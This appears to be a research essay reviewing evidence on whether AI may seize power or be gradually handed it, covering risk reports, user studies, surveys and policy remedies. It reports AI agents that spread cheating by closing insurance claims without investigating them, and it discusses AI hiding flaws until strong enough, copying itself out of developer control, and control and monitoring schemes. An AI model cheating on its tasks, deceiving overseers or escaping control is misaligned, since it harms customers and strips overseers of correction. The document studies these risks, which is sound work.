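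Developers who test one agent at a time could greatly underestimate how badly a large group will behave. For example, an insurer might test an AI claims system by running a single copy a thousand times and find almost no cheating. It then deploys hundreds of copies that can read one another's files. A few start closing difficult claims without investigating them, others see this and do the same, and soon the practice is normal. No copy planned this or gained anything lasting from it, but customers are worse off, even though the insurer's records look excellent.

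This is the best experimental evidence so far for harm without a central plan. It supports Kasirzadeh's view that many systems, none of them dangerous alone, could do serious damage together. EleutherAI modelled misbehaviour spreading as uncooperative systems help build successors like themselves, and these experiments suggest another way it could spread. But agents that cheat are not doing what their owners want, so the experiments don't support the version of gradual disempowerment in which every AI is obedient. They also can't show how far cheating would spread in a company whose staff looked for it and replaced the agents responsible.

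### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. In February it had called the risk very low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report has separate sections on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive as reasons. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that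 Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Kokotajlo's terms, METR was saying that trust-handoff had not yet happened at Anthropic. The models were safe mostly because they could not have caused a catastrophe, whatever their goals. That reassurance weakens with each more capable model, whereas reassurance from good alignment or reliable monitoring might not.

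The evidence on speed suggests that the risk may not stay low for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models also posed a low catastrophic risk from automated R&D. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the company had missed its own warning at a time when safety still depended largely on what its models couldn't do.

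## Evidence from how people use and work with AI

Today's models have limited abilities, which is some reassurance about takeover but much less about gradual disempowerment. If gradual disempowerment had begun, the signs would be in how people work, make decisions and govern, and tests of AI systems would largely miss them.

Most of those signs are ambiguous. For example, a town council's planning officers might use AI to draft decisions on building applications and come to accept 97 of every 100 drafts. That could happen because the drafts are good or because the officers have stopped thinking about them. Either way, applications would move faster and the council would hire fewer trainees.

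The two explanations have different implications only when somebody wants a different result. If officers can still spot a bad draft, councillors can still change the policy, and residents can still get a wrong decision reversed, AI is a useful tool however much of the work it does. Researchers now have a lot of data on how often people use AI and follow its advice, less on whether people notice its mistakes or can manage without it, and very little on whether a whole institution could change course.

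### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy before nature, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

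A chat transcript rarely shows what the user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. For example, confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

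The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot.

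The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. This makes the study awkward evidence for gradual disempowerment, because the economic part of that theory is about AI doing useful work well, and such work scores as almost harmless on the study's measure.

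Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations are unusual, and the mix of people doing so may have changed. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, for instance, fewer users would have left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

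Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and to those in which they had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, often because the user had expressed regret. So people may notice when they have acted against their own values, but they seem much worse at noticing when an AI has misled them.

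Developers often use such ratings to train a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and steers the AI towards them. The researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. Ordinary training therefore may not push AI towards disempowering people, but it doesn't reliably prevent disempowerment either. This modestly supports Davidson's story about customers who choose AI that flatters them.

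### From one user to a whole society

Sharma and colleagues suggest how these small effects could add up. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If a columnist let an AI decide what to argue and published four times as much as before, other columnists would have to do the same or lose their readers. After a while, much of what the public reads would reflect nobody's considered opinion, even though the columnists would all still have jobs and every column would still have a human name on it.

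This is plausible, but the researchers didn't observe it. They looked at conversations one at a time and couldn't follow a user across conversations, let alone a whole profession. They also say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

An insurer's customer whose claim was wrongly refused may understand exactly what happened, care about the right things and send a letter that says what they mean. By the study's definition this person is fully empowered, yet they can't get their money. On the other hand, a user with a delusion about a government plot can still vote. The study's low rates and rising trend therefore give little reason for either reassurance or alarm about gradual disempowerment.

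### Whether people notice that AI is wrong

Experiments, unlike the transcripts, can test what people do when the researchers know that the AI is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning questions, many with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it more than half the time. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. By convention this is a large effect (Cohen's h of 0.81, where the threshold is 0.8). In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers over 80 per cent of the time. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done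 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

People who can consult AI also become less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and more than doubled people's confidence. A penalty of ten cents for each mistake, with a reminder before every question, raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2 to 8 per cent. People without AI who faced the same penalty answered "I don't know" 41 per cent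 of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, and chatbots answer most questions about films correctly. Trusting one on a trivial question is a reasonable habit, even though it led people wrong in this experiment. It is more worrying that people barely adjusted when mistakes cost them money.

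People don't always defer to AI, though. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right three-quarters of the time and people overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. They rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. Since most of the advice was right, about two-thirds of their overrides were of correct advice. More detailed displays made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

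This result may matter more for gradual disempowerment than blind trust does. A manager who saw such figures would conclude that human checks make decisions worse and would have good reason to remove them. The insurer stopped checking claims for the same reason.

### Whether people lose the skill to do without it

If a council wanted to take planning decisions back from its AI system, it would need officers who could still make them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a small version of this problem with 1,222 people in three randomised trials. In the first, some participants solved twelve fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers. They then lost access to it without warning, and all participants had to solve three more problems alone.

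| Trial | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium. The second trial is more trustworthy because, in the first, the AI group may have included some weaker participants who would have been removed from the other group. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although in the second trial this difference could easily have been due to chance. Most of the harm was among those who said they had asked the AI for answers directly. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways from those who asked for answers.

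Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as "cognitive evidence" for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and because the test came immediately afterwards, nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The comparison group had also just practised on a dozen problems, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost skill.

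Two other trials were more realistic. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and co-authors, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), roughly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with either unrestricted GPT-4 or no AI. Students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that guided students did less harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the 52 developers took a quiz afterwards, and those with AI averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those without. The AI users were particularly weak at debugging, a skill they would need to check an AI's code.

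These people were all learning something new or practising something basic. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have, and the best of it comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the procedures they did unaided. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of unaided procedures. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the drop.

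A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. In those three periods, the experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of procedures. The range of likely effects excluded a fall as large as the Polish estimate, although this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between patients, and the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI and returned to roughly their old level without it. The Polish result is therefore a reason to keep studying the question, but not good evidence that AI generally makes experts worse.

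Pilots may be a better guide to what could happen over decades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that cockpit automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Officials would need very similar skills to take back control from an AI.

### Jobs and hiring

AI use at work is common but not yet routine for most employees. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, and above 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December.

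*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

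The insurer did this when it stopped taking trainees. AI is a possible cause of the decline, according to the study, but the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could do very little white-collar work unaided, so something else probably started it. A pre-pandemic trend is also an unreliable guide to what would have happened without AI.

Data on new graduates provide somewhat stronger evidence. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, links what graduates studied to their later employment and earnings. Among those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the evidence that AI plays a part, but notes that the slump in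 hiring by technology companies could also explain the results. The subjects most exposed to AI are often the ones those companies recruit from.

Even if AI caused all of this, the American economy would still depend heavily on human work, unlike the economies in models of full automation. These figures therefore can't test what Kulveit and his co-authors predict for a world that no longer needs human labour. They fit better with the earlier step, in which people invest less in human skill.

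### Governments that rely on AI

Sharma and colleagues mention a statistical analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to help write their speeches. The members still choose whether to deliver the speech and how to vote, and voters can remove them. But an AI that drafts their arguments influences their decisions, as with the president who relied on AI briefings.

The Dutch tax authority went further with much simpler technology. From 2013 it used an algorithm that learned from past cases to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. An official then had to review each flagged claim by hand, but was not told why the algorithm had given it a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of the algorithm and partly because of very harsh rules.

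Officially, the reviewers could overrule the algorithm, but they had little basis for a different judgement. Parents, journalists and members of parliament eventually stopped it, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. This took years, and many families had been ruined by then. Still, the country could correct the mistake because its parliament, press and courts didn't depend on the tax authority's software. Kulveit's group worries about a future in which all three depend on similar systems.

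### Influence that people can't get back

Kulveit and colleagues predict an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". Delegation to AI is easy to count, but most of it is reversible, and most of it is probably sensible.

The usage figures are only weak evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has, and then learns that most employees use AI. That finding is perhaps 95 per cent likely if disempowerment has begun and 90 per cent likely if AI is only a useful tool. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 10.5 per cent.

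Suppose the town council votes to take planning decisions back from its AI system, has the money to do it, and still fails. If that were 30 per cent likely under disempowerment and 3 per cent likely otherwise, the same person should raise their probability of disempowerment to about 53 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but no plausible numbers would make the first observation nearly as informative as this one.

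The Norwegian trial came closest to an observation of the second kind, because the researchers took the AI away and checked whether the doctors could still do the work. They could, but they had used it for only months, and their profession still trained people without it. Researchers have proposed more direct measures of human influence, but hardly anyone has tried the same experiment on a ministry or a large company. An institution whose AI works well has little reason to switch it off as a test, and the longer it waits, the more disruptive the test would be.

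## What surveys and forecasts show

Hardly anyone has tested whether an institution could take its decisions back from AI, so estimates of how likely AI is to seize power, or to be handed it gradually, depend largely on judgement. Researchers have surveyed one another several times, and some have published their own probabilities. Most of the questions don't distinguish between the two routes, so the figures are less informative than they seem.

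### Five scenarios in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened.

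In the first scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes the next two, in which the failure comes either from systems that seek influence or from systems that pursue easily measured goals. The last two are deliberate misuse and a war that AI makes worse. The median answer for each of these five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent.

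The median, or middle answer, can be the same for all five scenarios even if every researcher thinks one is much more likely than the rest, so similar medians don't show that researchers thought the scenarios about equally likely. Suppose five researchers each give 60 per cent to a different scenario and 10 per cent to each of the other four. The median for every scenario is 10 per cent, although each researcher thinks one scenario is six times as likely as any other.

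Respondents' answers varied a lot. Equal odds would have put each of the six options at about 17 per cent, but 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, and nearly two-thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70 per cent or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

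Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't measure how likely one is. A researcher who thought the chance was 1 per cent could have given the same answers as one who thought it was 50 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent, by contrast, was an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would happen at all.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. About 69 per cent of respondents said they considered the single-system scenario less likely than when they entered the field, although Clarke and his co-authors note that this may be because other scenarios had come to seem more likely to happen first. The option closest to gradual disempowerment was the one about easily measured goals, but in that scenario the AI pursues the wrong goals. Anyone who feared a gradual loss of power to obedient AI would have had to choose "other". The paper by Kulveit's group came out more than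 four years later.

### Safety leaders in 2026

A reader tried to use the 2020 results to work out how much effort each kind of safety work deserved. Clarke advised against this, partly because the scenarios overlap and one kind of work could reduce several risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees directly about effort. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

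The organisers first asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent.

Respondents disagreed about what the question meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded futures in which humanity deliberately empowers a successor species that keeps many human values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but said disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

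These readings could change the answers substantially. Two attendees might both see a 10 per cent chance of a hostile takeover and a separate 40 per cent chance that people knowingly hand power to AI systems with good values. If one counts only the takeover and the other counts both outcomes, they will answer 10 and 50 per cent although they expect the same things. The median of 25 per cent therefore shows that this group is very worried, but not which route to AI power it is worried about.

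The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each problem, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Making good futures better scored +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

If individual answers typically differed from the mean by about a point, the margin of error on the negative score from this group of 59 would be roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the true figure could easily be zero. The score also averages together respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later, who leaned substantially towards less. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per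 cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The split makes sense, because researchers have little time to solve alignment if AGI is only a few years away.

People can want more work on one risk while thinking another is more likely. Someone who considers misaligned takeover the greatest danger, for example, could still send the next researcher elsewhere because many people already work on it. One respondent said their answers depended mainly on which problems seemed most neglected. Still, in memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI, such as power concentration, could be as important as alignment. This is closer to Davidson's view than to Kulveit's. Davidson thinks power concentration is far more likely than all humans losing power to aligned AI.

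### Who the organisers asked

Kulveit criticised the survey in a comment below the results. He said the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question about effort confusing, because some people might want more of everything while others might assume a fixed total, so that more of one thing means less of another. He therefore wasn't surprised by the negative score.

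An organiser replied that the effect Kulveit described was real and that it was fair to call the group selected, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the memos had mattered less than Kulveit implied. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and some that the organisers had highlighted early got fewer votes. Many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full programme, though the organiser didn't have data to show this.

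The reply addresses the memos reasonably well but the invitations less well. Another commenter pointed out that several groups worry about existential risk without sharing the summit's outlook, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and researchers who study how multiple AI systems interact with society. The commenter put Kulveit among these researchers, where one would expect to find people worried about gradual disempowerment. An attendee thought about half of the commenter's five groups were decently represented.

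People who think the risk is tiny would rarely attend such a summit. Another commenter cited an earlier forecasting tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Nobody at the summit answered below 5 per cent, though its question was broader.

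### Experts outside the safety community

Surveys of other experts avoid some of this selection, but they can have low response rates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, believes people can switch off systems that misbehave, and thinks others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other sees AI as more like an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

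Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit into either cluster. Someone could believe that AI will always be a tool with a working off switch and still expect people to lose power, because an insurer that switched its system off would lose its customers to a rival. About 35 per cent of respondents agreed with Field's statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Responses to it therefore separate people who fear a takeover from people who don't, but they don't show who fears a gradual handover.

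Some national security professionals share longtermists' concern about losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of respondents thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. That result doesn't show whether they had in mind AI seizing power or being handed it gradually.

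### What a question about deaths leaves out

Forecasters need questions with answers that someone can check, which is much easier for deaths than for influence. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

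| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panellists who disagreed about these risks mostly agreed that faster progress raises them, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They differed on whether a disaster would reach the threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws first, as Garfinkel did. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Many of the experts therefore seem to expect some kind of warning.

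A forecaster could be certain that humans will lose all influence and still give the larger catastrophe a probability of zero, because it is defined by the number of deaths within a five-year period. Suppose that by 2070 AI systems make every important decision in every country and nobody can overrule them, but everyone is healthy and well housed. That would not count as a catastrophe, and neither would a bloodless coup by AI systems or by a dictator who uses them. Even if people died as machines took over farmland and water, the deaths might be spread over so many decades that no five-year period reached the threshold. An AI-designed plague, however, would count even if the survivors stayed firmly in charge. The panel's 10 per cent is therefore not evidence against gradual disempowerment, and it isn't comparable with the summit's 25 per cent.

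The panel also answered a question about democracy, which is closer to the subject. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now. This question is about power concentration, and the answer depends on an index of democracy that covers elections and civil liberties. A country might therefore keep its score even if its elected ministers approved whatever their AI advisers proposed.

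A broader definition of catastrophe creates the opposite problem. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last could include a bloodless loss of power. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same study, the experts gave power centralisation a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm even after practical countermeasures. But a large enough financial loss also qualifies, so the figure doesn't show how many of them expected anyone to lose power permanently.

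### Individual estimates

A few people who have thought about these risks for years have published more specific probabilities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave his in a comment on the summit survey. Greenblatt gave his in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he and Shlegeris recorded in 2025 and released in January 2026. Christiano's are in *My views on doom* (2023), and Critch's are in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024).

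| Person and date | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, 2026 | "AI takeover in the next ten years" | 35% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | "misaligned AI takeover", with no deadline | 35% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | "something goes catastrophically wrong", including misaligned takeover and human power grabs | 50% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | "an AI takeover" | 22% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | "most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI" | 20% |
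| Christiano, April 2023 | "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years | 46% |
| Critch, October 2024 | "humanity will lose control of one of the first few AGI systems", leading to extinction | 35% |
| Critch, October 2024 | "humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI", leading to extinction | A further 50% |

Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Critch each give a figure of 35 per cent, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Shlegeris's has a deadline, Greenblatt's has none, and Critch's counts only cases in which everyone dies.

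Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share human values. A slow, unplanned process could end that way, so his 22 per cent doesn't favour a sudden seizure over a gradual one. Most humans die within ten years in only half of that 22 per cent, so a question about deaths could miss many of the outcomes he counts as takeover. His total of 46 per cent adds 9 points for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other permanent mistakes, such as "driving ourselves crazy" or creating a lasting dystopia. He warned that his answer to the same question might be 33 per cent one day and 66 another.

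Greenblatt's estimates suggest that a longtermist may expect to lose more value through poor human choices than through misaligned AI takeover, even if takeover is the most likely disaster. He guesses that even if humans stay in control and the world is about as democratic as France, people will achieve only 10 to 20 per cent of the value they could, mostly because they won't think carefully about how to use the resources of space. He gives a probability of half to futures in which nothing goes catastrophically wrong. If that guess held in all of them, poor choices would lose 40 to 45 per cent of the achievable value on average, compared with about 35 per cent for misaligned takeover. Shlegeris similarly says that takeover doesn't feel like by far his largest uncertainty about the future. Neither gives a separate number for gradual disempowerment, and Greenblatt's guess about human control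 explicitly leaves out futures in which that control slowly decays.

Critch is the only one of the four who gives a probability that humanity will die out by gradually ceding control. He puts it at 50 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for dying out by losing control of early systems. The two add up to 85 per cent by 2050 because he counts gradual ceding only if humanity has survived the early period. He gives that a 65 per cent chance, so the probability that humanity dies out by ceding control if it gets that far is 50/65, or about 77 per cent.

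Critch's estimate of the chance that automated industry gradually drives humans extinct seems too high. One commenter doubted that this would be the cause of extinction if people had solved the problem of control, since technology that advanced could kill everyone much faster through an accident or a deliberate attack. Critch agreed that a quick extinction would more likely come from losing control of early systems, but he expects the gradual process to finish between 2040 and 2050. Another commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, and that AI could help them see it coming. For Critch's estimate to be right, nearly all of those people would have to keep failing to protect their own lives for many years. It would be easier to defend a high probability that people lose influence but stay alive.

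The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of doom at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Such estimates may still be useful, because they can show which dangers a person takes most seriously and what would change their mind. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under his most ambitious safety plan and 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If he is even roughly right, the risk depends heavily on how much effort people put into safety.

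## What each view implies for safety work now

Which safety work seems most useful depends partly on how someone expects AI to gain power. Research that makes AI more obedient might do a great deal to prevent a takeover, but it might do nothing about a gradual handover in which, for example, an insurer no longer needs to listen to its customers.

### Stopping a takeover

People who expect a takeover put alignment first, because an AI that doesn't want power won't seize it, however capable it becomes. They worry most about how little time there may be. Developers can't rely on trial and error, because an AI could hide a dangerous flaw until it was strong enough to act on it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that solving the problem will probably take more than a year. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence,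 and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safe training may also be slower.

Alignment may be solved late, so other defences have to be ready first. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, might reveal aims that are not apparent from the system's behaviour. Tests for dangerous behaviour show what a system does when it can cheat or escape, and good security stops it from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

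Kokotajlo would have developers begin with AI control, which means assuming that a system may be hostile and trying to get useful work out of it safely. Separately trained AI systems would monitor one another while teams of attackers looked for holes in the defences. Developers would then use interpretability and better training data to make honest, cooperative systems about as capable as top human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would do alignment research and eventually design AI that people could understand properly or even prove safe.

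The second step is probably the riskiest, because if the expert systems only seemed honest, they could pass their faults on to everything they designed. But the first step has the most obvious room for improvement. Nobody was watching the agents in real time during the break-ins of summer 2026, and fixing that doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

### Keeping people's influence

Alignment research helps much less if the danger is that obedient AI will make citizens unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and aligning whole systems such as the economy.

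Kulveit's group proposes, among other measures, tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. Suppose labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If the ten points went to landlords, the fall has little to do with AI. If they went to AI that does office work, people are becoming less necessary in the way the group fears. Ordinary statistics count both kinds of income as capital, which would make the two cases hard to tell apart.

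Even a good figure for AI's share wouldn't show who decides what the AI does. Two of the group's other measures come closer: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. The group also suggests using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand their laws. This is a poor measure by itself, since tax law was too complex for most people to understand long before AI.

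Limits on AI could include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning property, and taxes on the revenue it generates. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it. For example, an insurer required to have a person approve every claim denial could hire one employee to approve 3,000 denials a day. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that don't.

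To strengthen human control, the group suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate might read a customer's insurance policy, find 400 other people with the same complaint and prepare a joint case. But the group doubts that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long term, because it would leave the state more exposed to a culture that had itself gone wrong.

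The last remedy, which they call "ecosystem alignment", is also the least developed. It would mean working out how a mixture of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving people when each AI follows only its own instructions. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which remedies would work, and guesses that more research is the best way to help for now.

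### What a token tax would and wouldn't do

A token tax is one of the more concrete policies proposed. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage tax to that charge. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so even countries with no AI companies or large data centres would receive revenue.

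AI companies could evade the tax by underreporting tokens, so data centre operators would check the counts, at first without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge according to the average use of similar models, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before income from AI weakens their reasons to look after citizens.

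The proposed tax has a large gap because it would apply only to final consumers. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would pay no tax on the AI's tokens, because it would be buying them as a business. Exempting businesses avoids discouraging investment, but slowing the replacement of workers is one of the main reasons economists have given for taxing robots, and this tax would do little to slow it. The tax would be more useful for raising money.

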